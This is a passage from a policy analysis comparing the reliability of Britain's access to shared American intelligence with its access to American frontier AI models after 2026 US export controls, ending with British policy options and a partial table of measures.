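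| New Zealand, 1985 | Ban on nuclear ships | Readmit US ships | Reagan | Most defence intelligence and US assessments | Raw intercepts and Five Eyes membership | Until 2006 or 2009 | No |
| Britain, 2020 | Huawei in 5G networks | Exclude Huawei | Nobody; officials only made threats | Nothing | All sharing | No cutoff | Yes, mainly because of US chip controls |
| Ukraine, March 2025 | Quarrel at the White House | Join peace talks | Trump | Targeting data and commercial imagery | Possibly some missile warning | About a week | Yes |
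| Ukraine, October 2026 | Strikes on Russian refineries | Stop the strikes | Unknown; Washington denies any halt | Some missile warnings | Most intelligence | Three failures in eight days | Briefly at most |
| Anthropic's models, June 2026 | Doubts about Fable 5's safeguards | None on allies | Lutnick | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Older models | 18 days; longer abroad for Mythos 5 | Not asked to |
| British testers, autumn 2026 | Powerful new models | US agencies test first | Office of the National Cyber Director | Early access to Mythos 5.1, perhaps others | Testing of GPT-6 Astra | About 40 days | Not known to have been asked |

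### Partial cutoffs and repeated threats

The United States is not known to have stopped all intelligence sharing in any of the five intelligence cases. It came closest in March 2025, but even then officials disagreed about whether missile warnings had stopped. Threats are more common. Besides those in the table, Washington hinted that Britain could lose intelligence if Harold Wilson cut defence spending, and it threatened Ukraine again in November 2025. By contrast, the June 2026 order ended allies' access to two models completely and without warning, because Washington was not bargaining with them.

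Which intelligence stops depends partly on how it is delivered. In 1973 Britain mainly lost photographs from satellites and spy planes, according to the historian Richard Aldrich, whose book on GCHQ is the source for the blog post *‘We don’t have to stay, Henry’* (2011). A senior RAF officer flew to Washington every week to collect the pictures, and after Kissinger's order he found that "the bag just was not there". One official could withhold the bag, but separating the NSA from GCHQ would have been harder. Ukraine lost its commercial satellite images in 2025 almost as simply, when an administrator closed some accounts.

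Washington seldom calls a cutoff a punishment. Kissinger planned to present his cutoff as a reassessment of liaison relations. Shultz (1985), in *Response to New Zealand Port Ban*, told Reagan that the government would have to "reassess" its cooperation with New Zealand but was not seeking retribution. The exception is March 2025, when Trump's envoy compared the cutoff to hitting a mule with a plank.

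The stoppages lasted from days to more than twenty years. Most of the short ones had short-lived causes, such as a round of negotiations or a safety review. New Zealand's ban was a standing policy and later a law, so the American grievance remained, and Washington lost little by keeping New Zealand out. New Zealand's GCSB lost its place at the Allied Far East SIGINT Conference, a meeting on signals intelligence, according to a dissertation cited by Filer.

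How long a cutoff lasts is a poor guide to the harm it does. A week without targeting data can lead to deaths in a country at war, while New Zealand spent two decades with reduced access to American intelligence and did not face an invasion.

### Why some allies gave way

Ukraine in March 2025 is the only clear case of an ally doing what Washington wanted after losing American intelligence, and it had lost American weapons supplies too. Heath's concessions in 1973 are harder to judge. Robb calls American pressure effective against Heath and less so against Wilson. But *Kissinger and the Diplomacy of Coercive Linkage in the “Special Relationship”*, which he wrote with R. Gerald Hughes, concludes that the policy never achieved what Kissinger sought. The two judgements are compatible because Heath gave way only on procedure.

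In any bargain, the side that can more easily do without the other has the advantage. *Not at Any Price* (Bolsinger, 2021) found that this also holds for secret intelligence relationships. Its case was Pakistan, which hosted an American listening post near Peshawar in the 1950s and 1960s. The post gave a much poorer country bargaining power, but how much depended on how badly the Americans needed the post and what alternatives they had.

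Britain had more to offer. Lord Carrington, Heath's defence secretary, argued that its remaining island territories gave the Americans facilities on a scale that nobody else could provide. He also admitted that Britain could not assess the main military developments in the Soviet bloc and China without American intelligence. Both countries stood to lose from a break, so Kissinger looked for a way to need Britain less. On the day he told Nixon about the cutoff, he also discussed nuclear cooperation with France. He told Schlesinger that the British "might buck up" if they knew that Washington had "another option", according to the State Department's *Western Europe Regional, 1973–1976*.

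Urgency helps explain why Ukraine gave way and New Zealand did not. Ukraine needed immediate warning of where Russian missiles were heading, whereas New Zealand had no enemy nearby.

New Zealand also had better substitutes than Ukraine did. Britain and Australia could keep sending it their own intelligence, and it had earned some goodwill. Filer describes how a New Zealand station intercepted Argentine naval signals for the British during the Falklands War of 1982. Calder Walton told the Belfer Center it was "possible, but doubtful" that the other Five Eyes members and European states could replace American intelligence for Ukraine.

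Ukraine's different responses in March 2025 and October 2026 probably reflect what Washington asked for. Urgency cannot explain them, because Ukraine was just as exposed to missiles in October 2026, yet by mid-November it was openly striking refineries again. In March 2025 Ukraine had to accept a ceasefire that would bind it only if Russia accepted too. In October 2026 Washington wanted it to give up one of its most effective ways of hurting Russia, and Russia hit a power plant within hours of the announced ceasefire. Heath likewise gave way on the part of the dispute that was easiest for him to concede, while Lange would have had to break an election promise to comply.

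The purpose of a threat also matters. Political scientists distinguish deterrence, which aims to stop a government from starting something, from compellence, which aims to make it act or reverse course. Compellence is usually harder because the government has to back down in public. Washington failed to make New Zealand drop its ban, but the same sanctions may have discouraged other allies from copying it. A government under pressure must also believe that giving in will end the punishment. Washington promptly restored intelligence sharing with Ukraine after the Jeddah talks in March 2025. In October 2026, it could hardly promise to resume sharing that it denied having stopped.

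### When officials resist, and when they go first

Aldrich's account suggests that American agencies did not fully obey Kissinger. The NSA replied that its relationship with GCHQ rested on "a binding international treaty" and that it would have to look into the matter, which Aldrich reads as a polite way of saying that it meant to ignore him. The CIA gave an evasive answer, and some of its stations abroad went on working with the British. But Aldrich also writes that the NSA "went quiet" at first, so even the more defiant agency may have complied for a time. *A Most Divisive Year*, a thesis on the 1973 quarrel, goes too far in concluding that cooperation between the two bureaucracies continued "unabated", since the RAF officer came home without the photographs.

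The NSA's director also defended New Zealand's place in the signals intelligence partnership in 1985. Ukraine had supporters in the CIA in March 2025, but no American agency had a joint system with Ukraine to protect.

Officials do not always restrain the politicians, however. In the second half of 2024, during the Gaza war, American intelligence officials cut off a live drone video feed that Israel was using to look for hostages and Hamas fighters. Banco and Landay of Reuters reported this in December 2025, citing six people familiar with the matter. The officials worried that Israel was mistreating Palestinian prisoners and had not given enough assurance that it would use American information lawfully. US law requires such assurances before agencies share intelligence. The feed stayed off for at least a few days and came back after Israel gave the assurances.

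President Biden's policy throughout was to support Israel with weapons and intelligence, and Reuters could not establish whether he knew about the cutoff. In his last weeks in office, intelligence officials proposed a more formal cutoff, and he declined. An ally that looks only at the president's attitude may therefore overestimate or underestimate how secure its access to US intelligence is.

### Threats that also hurt the sender

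A government is more likely to believe a threat if carrying it out would do little harm to the country making it. *Using the Carrot as the Stick*, a study of foreign aid and sanctions, applies this to aid donors. Trade sanctions hurt businesses in the country that imposes them, but cutting aid saves money and causes less resentment at home. The study therefore predicts that governments that receive a lot of aid from a country will give in more readily when that country threatens sanctions.

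The US gives Ukraine intelligence much as it gives aid, while its exchange with Britain is closer to trade, because American agencies would also lose from a serious break. That helps explain why London discounted the threat over Huawei but took the chip rule seriously. Springsteen had already warned in 1973 that harsh measures against Britain would probably bring retaliation.

Once a government has carried out a threat despite the damage to itself, however, others have more reason to believe the next one. Ukraine's experience in March 2025 made the warnings of October 2026 credible, while Wilson had learned to ignore threats that led to nothing.

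The harm to the United States may also come later. The Atlantic Council's *By alienating its intelligence partners, the US risks losing more than trust* warns that allies could respond to American unpredictability by limiting what they share, building partnerships around a region or language, or looking for alternatives to American data systems. A president who wants a quick result may give little weight to losses that his successor will bear. That would make a threat to cut off intelligence more believable than long-term American interests would suggest.

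In *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion*, Drezner (1998) used game theory to model how expectations of future disputes affect coercion. A government that expects many more disputes with another will threaten it more readily, but the target will be more reluctant to give in, for fear of weakening its position in the next one. Coercion between allies should therefore be rare but fairly effective. Heath's procedural concessions fit that prediction, but New Zealand's refusal does not. The theory also suggests that frequent threats against allies are self-defeating, because an ally that expects another demand soon has less reason to meet the current one.

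The weaker ally can also put pressure on the stronger one. Spindel (2023) argues in *Arms for influence?* that great powers often have less influence over junior partners than their strength suggests, because they care about their reputation with other allies. A junior partner can alarm those allies by complaining that its protector is abandoning or mistreating it. Spindel calls this "loyalty coercion". It works only if the great power thinks its commitments are connected and an audience identifies with the complaint, and it works better for a partner with a record of cooperation. In her two main cases, both about arms sales during the Cold War, Taiwan got more weapons from Washington this way, while Pakistan tried and failed.

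Britain should be good at this, since few allies have a longer record of cooperation. New Zealand was badly placed in 1985 because it had openly defied the United States, and Washington wanted the other allies to see the consequences. Whether Spindel's argument holds depends heavily on who is president, though. British lobbying after the June 2026 order failed with an administration that cared little about seeming a loyal ally.

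### Quarrels without a known cutoff

The seven cases cannot show how often a quarrel with Washington leads to a loss of intelligence, because the table includes only cases in which a cutoff happened or was threatened. Three serious quarrels in which nobody has reported a cutoff give a better sense of how common cutoffs are.

West Germany also angered Washington in autumn 1973, by objecting when Israeli ships loaded American arms at one of its ports. The State Department prepared a list of ways to punish Bonn to go with the one for London. But Springsteen warned Kissinger in *Possible Pressure Points on the FRG* that the Germans "generally have better leverage in most areas" than the United States. Washington was often asking Bonn for favours, and he expected German retaliation to be "highly effective".

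In 1991 the George H. W. Bush administration withheld $10 billion in loan guarantees from Israel to stop it building settlements in the occupied territories. Prime Minister Yitzhak Shamir refused to freeze construction and lost the next election. His successor, Yitzhak Rabin, agreed to restrict construction, and the guarantees went ahead. This open financial coercion of a close partner arguably worked better than any of the intelligence cutoffs.

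In 2020 Trump announced that he would withdraw troops from Germany after long complaining about its defence spending. German leaders protested that their country was a loyal ally, and Biden halted the withdrawal the next year. Spindel credits the protests for the reversal, although Biden wanted good relations with Europe anyway. At the time of Trump's announcement, American officials were also threatening Germany's access to intelligence because of Huawei, but no cutoff is known to have followed.

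Judging by these quarrels, an intelligence cutoff seems unusual even in a bad dispute. Walton similarly says in his Belfer Center interview that governments do switch off intelligence relationships, but usually with countries that are not close allies. The 1973 comparison is less reassuring for Britain, because it received far more American intelligence than West Germany did and Kissinger therefore had more to withhold. A close relationship makes a complete break harmful to both sides, but it also creates more small things to withhold.

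None of this would have helped anyone predict the AI order of June 2026. Washington and London had no quarrel over Anthropic's models, but their good relations did not protect Britain.

The sample has a second bias because it omits threats that succeeded out of public view. Drezner (2003) argues in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* that a government that would rather concede than suffer sanctions has every reason to concede when they are threatened. Most successful coercion should therefore end before sanctions begin, and the sanctions that governments do impose will tend to fall on stubborn targets. If the same is true of intelligence, the table makes American pressure look weaker than it is. For example, it would not include a case in which a British minister quietly dropped a plan after the American ambassador objected.

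### Cases that stayed secret

Until Reuters reported the Israeli cutoff in December 2025, the dispute over Gaza would have looked like another serious quarrel without one. A cutoff could also have gone unreported in West Germany in 1973 or in the other two cases. The Israeli episode fits Drezner's argument in one respect, because the officials wanted assurances that Israel could easily give, and a short cutoff got them without a public dispute. The Reuters report does not establish whether Israel then behaved differently.

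Older records are only slightly more open. Aldrich found in 2007 that the British Cabinet Office was still refusing to release further papers on the 1973 cutoff. The Reagan Library's *ANZUS-Intelligence (2)* file lists an eight-page memo from one official, Abramowitz, to another, Armacost, dated 4 February 1985, the day New Zealand refused the USS Buchanan. In 2017, reviewers declined to release the memo and a draft paper on exchanges.

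A complete halt to intelligence sharing with a close ally would be hard to keep secret, because it would interrupt the work of thousands of people in both countries and some of them would talk. The absence of such a case from the record is therefore fairly good evidence that it has not happened. A private threat, or the loss of one video feed for a few days, can stay hidden for years, especially if the ally gives in and does not want to admit it. The record is thus much better evidence of how rare total cutoffs are than of how often allies give in.

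## Whether AI access would be more or less secure than intelligence sharing

Britain's access to American AI is probably less secure than its access to American signals intelligence. Britain has had one well-documented intelligence cutoff in just over fifty years, in 1973, but it lost access to new American models twice between June and October 2026. Counting incidents is a crude test because both AI interruptions were short and neither is known to have been a punishment for British policy. Comparing how the two supplies work is a better guide, and intelligence is not more secure on every point.

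### What Britain gives in return

Britain gets American intelligence mostly in exchange for help such as GCHQ's intercepts and the use of British bases. American agencies rely on both and would lose them in a serious break. British customers, by contrast, pay American companies for AI. If Washington cut off Britain's access, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would lose revenue, but the Commerce Department would lose nothing it needs for its own work.

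Some Americans also think little of Britain's intelligence contribution. Mark Dubowitz, who heads the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, wrote that the United States gets "diminishing value" from its four Five Eyes partners, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trashing the Five Eyes alliance would be very foolish*. But Dubowitz does not run an agency that uses the material, and the NSA, which does use it, defended the exchange in 1973 and 1985.

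Britain's main contribution in AI is AISI's testing, which the companies value but the US government needs less. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that it is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the strongest ones. An American official who wanted to stop British testing could therefore expect to manage without it, whereas replacing GCHQ's coverage would be much harder. AISI also gives its testing software away, so Britain could not easily withhold it in a dispute.

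### Who can soften an order

British and American intelligence officers work in each other's headquarters and share stations, and some softened earlier cutoffs. But AI companies have no British officials on staff. They do employ foreigners, but the June order barred even Anthropic's foreign employees from the two models.

Companies can resist orders in ways that intelligence agencies cannot. An NSA officer who disagrees with one can quietly delay it or argue against it in private, but Anthropic publicly disputed the June order on the day it arrived. One of its customers later sued, whereas no ally can go to an American court to demand intelligence.

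But Anthropic obeyed the order, and in the same statement it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. A British minister should therefore not expect AI companies to oppose every restriction that loses them foreign customers, and they may even support one that applies equally to their competitors.

Depending on a company also exposes Britain to that company's disputes with Washington. A senior official blamed the June order on Anthropic's "recklessness" and said the company's behaviour had created a lack of trust, according to FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. British diplomats can do little to settle such a dispute, though they can try to repair their own government's relations with Washington.

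### How finely Washington can cut, and how soon it hurts

Washington can withhold intelligence selectively, down to a single subject or video feed. AI access can be almost as selective. Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 while everyone else waited, and a company can give a tester a model but refuse to switch off the model's safeguards.

The June order was much less selective. It applied by nationality, which Anthropic could not check, so Americans lost the models too. An order aimed at Britain could apply by location instead. AI companies already limit the countries they serve, and blocking British accounts would leave most American customers unaffected. Some British users would disguise their location, but a hospital or ministry could not run its services that way. The June order's disruption in the United States is therefore a poor guide to how a cutoff aimed at Britain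 would affect Americans.

Losing intelligence can cause harm immediately, as with missile warnings, or very slowly. Byman warns in a 2025 study for CSIS that poor sharing can leave allies slow to recognise threats from China, Russia and Iran, and that this damage is hard to measure. The harm from losing AI depends on what the user was doing with it. A civil servant drafting letters can switch to an older model the same morning. A security team looking for flaws in a power company's network faces a greater risk, because attackers may find the flaws first. Both will have more to lose as they build more of their work around the newest models.

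For ordinary work, AI is easier to replace than shared intelligence. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, its customers could still use Opus 4.8 or a competitor's model, whereas no British ally could replace the American satellite network at any price. But an American competitor is a useful substitute only when Washington's dispute is with one company. If Washington barred every American company from supplying Britain, users would have to use weaker models from elsewhere, and their weakness would matter most in cyber defence.

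### Why access might hold

American AI companies have strong commercial reasons to keep serving allies. Anthropic has announced a partnership with Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian company, under which 50,000 Tata employees in 56 countries will get Claude and Tata will build products on it for banks, hospitals and governments. Customers will hesitate to build such products on a model they could suddenly lose, so a cutoff would cost the company future sales as well as current ones. The US government has a stake in this too. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, wrote in December that cooperation between the companies and the government was essential to America's "commercial leadership", VandeHei reports.

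The interruptions so far have also been mild. Commerce lifted the June controls after 18 days, and Washington reportedly dropped its objection to British testing about 40 days after Mythos 5.1 came out. Washington is not known to have used either interruption to demand a change in British policy. Besides AISI's testing, Britain offers bases and intelligence, and a president who wanted to keep those would have reason not to provoke London over AI.

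But Britain already had all of that in June, when a source close to Trump said Britain had "zero chance" of special treatment. Foreign revenue did not prevent the order either. The administration was willing to take the models away from American customers as well, which cost Anthropic more than losing Britain would have.

The interruptions were probably short because their causes were easy to remove. Anthropic could train a new safeguard in two weeks. If Washington objected to a British law, such as one requiring American companies to submit models for testing, the dispute could last as long as the law did. New Zealand lost access to some American intelligence for more than twenty years because of its nuclear ban.

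The end of the June controls also gave Britain no assurance, because Commerce can restore them. Lutnick said that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). Those interests will usually overlap with Britain's, but the US government decides what they are.

Commercial pressure is still a good reason to expect long cutoffs to be rare. Each extra week costs the companies more and gives their customers more reason to complain. Commercial pressure offers less protection against short cutoffs, because a company can absorb a few weeks of losses more easily than a fight with the government that regulates it.

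### Why it might fail

If its hosted access is cut, Britain has only the models the provider leaves running. Anthropic switched off both models within hours of receiving Lutnick's letter, and no other department had to approve the order. Greenberg Traurig, an American law firm, called the order the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons. A second order would be easier to write because officials now have an example to work from and know how a company responds.

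Britain may also be denied models without knowing they exist. VandeHei reports that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", and compares the NSA's role to a secret regulatory regime. If a company withdraws a model before announcing it, British officials may not know to ask for it. With intelligence sharing, a liaison officer in Washington would at least notice when familiar reports stopped arriving.

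Under the voluntary process that Trump ordered in June, US agencies can have a new model for up to 30 days before any trusted partner receives it, the German broadcaster DW explains. Britain could therefore wait up to a month for each new model even if Washington never ordered a cutoff.

There are two good reasons to doubt this pessimism. First, hosted access can be restored as quickly as it can be removed. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the day after Commerce lifted the controls, whereas some of New Zealand's intelligence links took decades to recover. Second, intelligence sharing is less well protected than the UKUSA Agreement suggests. Kissinger was able to stop the RAF's weekly bag of satellite photographs without a formal order.

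These answers are more reassuring about how long a cutoff would last than about how often one would happen. Because AI access is easy to restore, an official can suspend it as a precaution and expect to do little lasting harm. Ending the exchange between GCHQ and the NSA would require dismantling systems that both countries use, so no sensible official would do it to gain two weeks for a safety review. Britain should therefore expect more frequent interruptions in AI than in signals intelligence, most of them shorter than New Zealand's exclusion.

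### When allies withhold from Washington

Allies also supply intelligence and can withhold it, which should make Washington more careful about cutting them off. Britain had helped the US Coast Guard find drug smugglers in the Caribbean for years, but in autumn 2025 it stopped sharing some intelligence because it feared that the United States would use it to attack boats unlawfully, according to Just Security's *The International Law Obligation of States to Stop Intelligence Support*. Daily Sabah's *UK halts sharing some intel with US over deadly Caribbean strikes* reported that Downing Street did not deny the story. The Washington Examiner's *UK stops sharing some intel with US over drug vessel strikes* (2025) quoted a government spokesperson who still called the United States Britain's "closest ally on security and intelligence".

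Just Security's *Early Edition* (2025) reports that Canada planned to keep working with the US Coast Guard but told Washington not to use Canadian intelligence to target boats for deadly strikes. This position was narrower than some accounts suggest. It resembles ordinary originator control, except that it limits how the recipient uses the material.

Himes and Castro (2025), two Democratic members of Congress, described other cases in a letter to Gabbard. The heads of the Dutch civilian and military intelligence agencies said they had reduced what they shared with the United States, including intelligence on Russia. One of them cited concerns about politicised intelligence and human rights. Colombia's president, Gustavo Petro, ordered the country's law enforcement intelligence to suspend all dealings with American security agencies for as long as the boat strikes continued.

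Only Petro is known to have attached a demand. Britain and Canada seem mainly to have wanted to avoid helping with strikes they considered illegal. The withholding achieved little as pressure, since the strikes continued and had killed 83 people by the time Just Security discussed the legal issues. But these cases show that close allies can withhold some intelligence without ending the whole relationship.

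Britain has no comparable way to retaliate over AI. It could stop AISI from sharing its test results, but that would mostly hurt the AI companies, which might be on Britain's side. Threatening to withhold intelligence would be much stronger, but it would risk Britain's access to US intelligence, which is more secure than its access to AI, and Washington could withhold far more in return. A British government would probably make that threat only if it had already lost something more important than early access to one model.

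Allies are also looking for intelligence elsewhere. Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, is seeking partnerships to limit Britain's dependence on American data, according to Intelligence Online's *Blaise Metreweli, prospectrice éperdue d'alliances de renseignement face à l'instabilité américaine* (2026). The Atlantic Council reports that Sweden's parliament has approved changes needed to create a civilian foreign intelligence agency, and that Japan is setting up a central intelligence body. Some Australian experts want a classified audit of their country's dependence on Washington.

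Distrust of the United States is only one reason for these changes. Sweden was also responding to the war in Ukraine, and Japan has long worried about weak espionage laws. The European Commission has been strengthening its ability to combine intelligence from member states under plans that, according to Just Security, long predate the boat strikes. The new arrangements should still give Washington somewhat less leverage over intelligence. Each of these countries collects some intelligence of its own that it can exchange, but few of them have a frontier model to offer.

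### Whether allies can see the December cryptography findings

AI itself has produced findings that Washington wanted to keep secret. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, testing unreleased models, separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. On 2 December 2026, the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed such discoveries, and said the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that British and Australian agencies joined the Americans in urging organisations to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand quantum computers.

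Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December that the companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government, had restricted access to the findings, and would not publish their methods. The statement did not mention allied governments.

Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, said the agency had nevertheless learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He called the discovery new and "valid" but would not name the algorithms affected. He said questions about who had made it and why the details were secret were "for NSA".

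Nobody has said publicly whether the NCSC received the mathematics or only a warning. Whitehouse's confidence suggests that British experts saw some of the evidence, though he may have been relying on the NSA's judgement. He refused to discuss the details, as originator control would require in either case. The companies and the administration had been discussing their progress since the summer, according to VandeHei, so Britain could have learned of the discovery months before the announcement or only days before.

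The two countries' timetables are only weak evidence that Britain knows less about the danger than the United States does. The NSA told operators of America's most sensitive networks to speed up at once, and Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems by mid-2027, while the NCSC kept its 2030 deadline for the highest-priority British systems. But the British deadline covers organisations of every kind, and Whitehouse said that about 70 percent of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection. The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026) also reports that Burnham's office said it agreed with the NSA's assessment.

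The UKUSA Agreement may give GCHQ a claim to more. Its 1956 text covers codebreaking and requires notice when either side withholds a technique. If those terms still apply and cover a discovery that a company has passed to the NSA, the Americans could withhold the method but would have to tell GCHQ that they were doing so. Britain has no comparable agreement with the US government about AI models.

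Allies may find it harder to get access to future cryptographic discoveries. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NSA is considering rules that would require US security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work at AI companies and give the agency a first look at important findings. Normally only US citizens can get a clearance, so British researchers at these companies would probably have to leave such work unless the rules made an exception. The NSA may also limit how far commercial users can probe cryptographic algorithms for flaws. A British agency using an ordinary commercial account could then lose a tool for checking its own encryption.

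These are still proposals. Reuters, whose report Constantin summarises, could not establish whether they would become formal rules or how widely they would apply. Its sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused their cryptographic research at the NSA's request. VandeHei was less sure that all three had.

Britain therefore still received a warning despite the limits, but it came through the intelligence partnership. If Washington classifies more of what AI discovers, Britain will depend on that partnership for the most sensitive results, whatever it arranges with the companies. That could help Britain, because its access to intelligence is more secure than its access to AI. But a cutoff of intelligence could now also deprive Britain of some of the most valuable AI findings.

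### Frequent short cutoffs against a rare long one

AI interruptions may be more frequent than intelligence cutoffs without doing more harm. The following example is illustrative, and all its figures are invented.

Suppose a British agency uses a hosted American model to find flaws in government networks. If the agency loses access to the newest model, it falls back on an older one that does 80 percent of the work, so it gets 20 percent less value from each day's use. After 30 days, attackers have begun using better models, and the older model does only 40 percent of what the agency needs. From then on, the agency gets 60 percent less value each day than it would with full access.

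Two 20-day cutoffs a year would cause a yearly loss of 2 × 20 × 0.2 = 8 units. A single two-year (730-day) cutoff would cause a loss of (30 × 0.2) + (700 × 0.6) = 426 units. If the chance of such a cutoff starting in any year is 2 percent, the expected yearly loss is 0.02 × 426, or about 8.5 units.

| | Two 20-day cutoffs a year | 2 percent yearly chance of a two-year cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from each cutoff, with an older model | 4 units | 426 units |
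| Expected yearly loss, with an older model | 8 units | 8.5 units |
| Expected yearly loss, with no substitute | 40 units | 14.6 units |

If an older model is available as a fallback, the two risks are almost equal. The long cutoff is the worse risk if its yearly chance is above about 1.9 percent, or once in 53 years. A British planner cannot tell whether the true figure is 1 percent or 3 percent from seven cases that involve different countries and two different goods.

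The result reverses if an agency has no substitute model. Every day of a cutoff then does a full unit of damage, and the expected damage from frequent short cutoffs is almost three times that from rare long ones. Such an agency should therefore worry most about interruptions like those of 2026, even if each lasts only a few weeks.

Averages also hide the difference between short interruptions and long ones. An agency can plan for two bad fortnights a year, but it would lose as much in a two-year cutoff as in 53 years of short ones, and an attacker who got into a government network during that time might do damage that restoring access could not undo. Interruptions to AI access have so far been short, but a dispute over a lasting British policy could cause a long one, as New Zealand's dispute did with intelligence.

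## How Britain could reduce its exposure to a loss of access

Since June 2026 British politicians have talked a lot about dependence on American AI, but they have done little that would keep a model running through another US order. The government's largest programme, a £1.1 billion AI Hardware Plan, came out four days before the order and mostly funds computing power, while the order withheld models. Other measures could limit the damage from a future cutoff, but few would have made much difference to the two interruptions of 2026.

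### The British response since June

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published *Science diplomacy* (2026) on 7 July, more than a year after opening an inquiry into how Britain uses science in foreign policy. The US order gave the committee a timely example, and MPs warned that scientists could lose access to AI, space and quantum technology "at a whim", according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026). Two days later the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, told the Commons that the order had proved "there is actually a kill switch", according to the transcript in Beyond the Vote's *Science, innovation and technology Committee* (2026).

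The committee wanted the government to explain what it meant by technology sovereignty, broadly a country's control over the technology it relies on. Keir Starmer had declined to publish a list of technologies that needed British investment, because that would mean "telegraphing our specific vulnerabilities to hostile actors". Out-Law's *Tech sovereignty* quotes the MPs' reply that secrecy probably hid nothing from Russia or China but was "leaving UK tech companies in the dark". They said ministers could, if necessary, share the information in confidence with the Intelligence and Security Committee. That would meet Starmer's objection, but the companies still wouldn't have the information.

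Ministers were also unclear about whether Britain should build its own frontier models. On 8 July the technology secretary told Onwurah's committee that she wanted sovereign capability in frontier models, chips and computing power. In evidence the same day for the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said Britain was not trying to spend "a huge amount of public money" on a frontier language model, and preferred fields such as drug discovery and computer vision. The two statements are compatible if the technology secretary meant specialist models in fields like these, but Britain would then still depend on foreign companies for the kind of model it lost access to in June.

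In August the Financial Times reported that the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of what Britain would lose without access to frontier models. *A Preview of Everyone's Problem* (2026), a summary of the newspaper's report by the software company Lumenova AI, describes the assessment's two parts. The first examines the harm to British firms if they go even a few weeks without a new model that foreign competitors are using. The second examines whether foreign users of the newest models could exploit flaws in British systems before anyone fixed them. Officials expected to finish within weeks, but the government does not appear to have published the result.

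Any estimate of the cost of a cutoff would deserve some caution. In November Narayan acknowledged that a £400 billion figure for AI's contribution to growth came from a report that Google had commissioned (Stan, 2026, *UK AI growth figure of £400bn came from a Google report*). The government now expects £120 billion by 2030. Neither figure measures that cost, which would depend on how long the cutoff lasted and what users could switch to.

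The UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) combines public and private money. Its largest item is a £750 million national supercomputer, which ministers expect to deploy in 2030, according to the government's *A decisive shift to power British AI*. Most of the rest is £120 million for developing new chips, £80 million for skills, and up to £150 million for an investment fund that Playground Global, a Silicon Valley firm, will lead. The government published the plan a month before the MPs' warning, although SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government’s AI Sovereignty Plan* presents it as coming after.

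Startup Coalition's *Trump’s Anthropic Kill Switch is the AI Wake Up Call Britain Needs* says the government's measures are "the right answers" but of "completely the wrong magnitude". Their size is only part of the problem, because a supercomputer cannot replace Fable 5 unless Britain has a comparable model to run on it.

The government is relying more on the newest models. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), ministers promised to extend two pilots in which frontier AI had helped find and fix more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities in government systems. This is a sensible use of the technology, but a future cutoff would interrupt more of the government's security work as a result.

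### Accept dependence, build at home, or pool with others

*Locked in*, published on 11 November by the British think tank the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), divides the debate into two camps. One would accept dependence and negotiate the best terms it can. The other wants to spread Britain's reliance beyond the United States and build British technology that other countries need.

The best argument for accepting dependence is that Britain has no frontier model and would lose a lot by using a worse one. Narayan told MPs that settling for less than frontier models would itself reduce security, for instance in defence. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, made a related argument on 6 December, according to Mills's *UK AI Regulation Risks Cutting Britain Off Frontier Models* (2026). He said that laws to slow AI development would cut Britain off from frontier models, and that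 no country could restrain the global race by legislating alone. His warning about losing access also shows a drawback of dependence, since a government may drop a law before anyone in Washington has made a threat. His point about the global race would hold even if British access were secure. The University of Cambridge's *Navigating AI sovereignty* (2025) adds that Britain's partnerships with large technology companies give it access without building capacity at home.

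Those who want to build AI in Britain mostly ask for larger and steadier support. UKAI, a trade body for more than 270 British AI businesses, wants a single plan in place of scattered announcements (Woollacott, 2026). The government already had a £500 million fund for domestic AI companies and pledged another £60 million in October. Turobov (2025) would require the public sector to buy a rising share of its AI from British firms. That would give those firms reliable customers, though hospitals and ministries might have to use weaker tools while the firms caught up. IPPR doubts that even ambitious reform would give Britain control of a chokepoint, something other countries cannot do without.

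IPPR therefore proposes that Britain pool its capabilities with other middle powers until the group becomes indispensable. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) suggests that the Sovereign AI Fund back open-source AI developers in Britain, Europe and the Commonwealth. Together, these countries could build what none could afford alone, without displacing the relationship with the United States. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* lists sharing sovereignty as one of four options, alongside specialising in part of the supply chain, aligning with a superpower and hedging between suppliers.

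Jointly developing an open model would be a more practical form of pooling than combining leverage, provided that the model is good enough for people to use. Leverage depends on every member being willing to quarrel with Washington, which could offer any of them a separate deal. A joint model would need a lot of money, but members would not have to threaten Washington, and Washington could not switch the model off once they held the weights.

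### Six measures against the events of 2026

| Measure | Against the June order | Against the September request | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee from a company | No help | Perhaps some | Little money |
| Guarantee from Washington | Perhaps, for named organisations | Yes, if Washington kept it | Concessions on other policies |
| Weights held in Britain | Little help | No help | Secure computers and the risk of theft |
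| Open-weight fallback | Little help | No help | Computers, staff and security checks |
| Several suppliers | Yes, for most work | No help | Extra contracts and testing |
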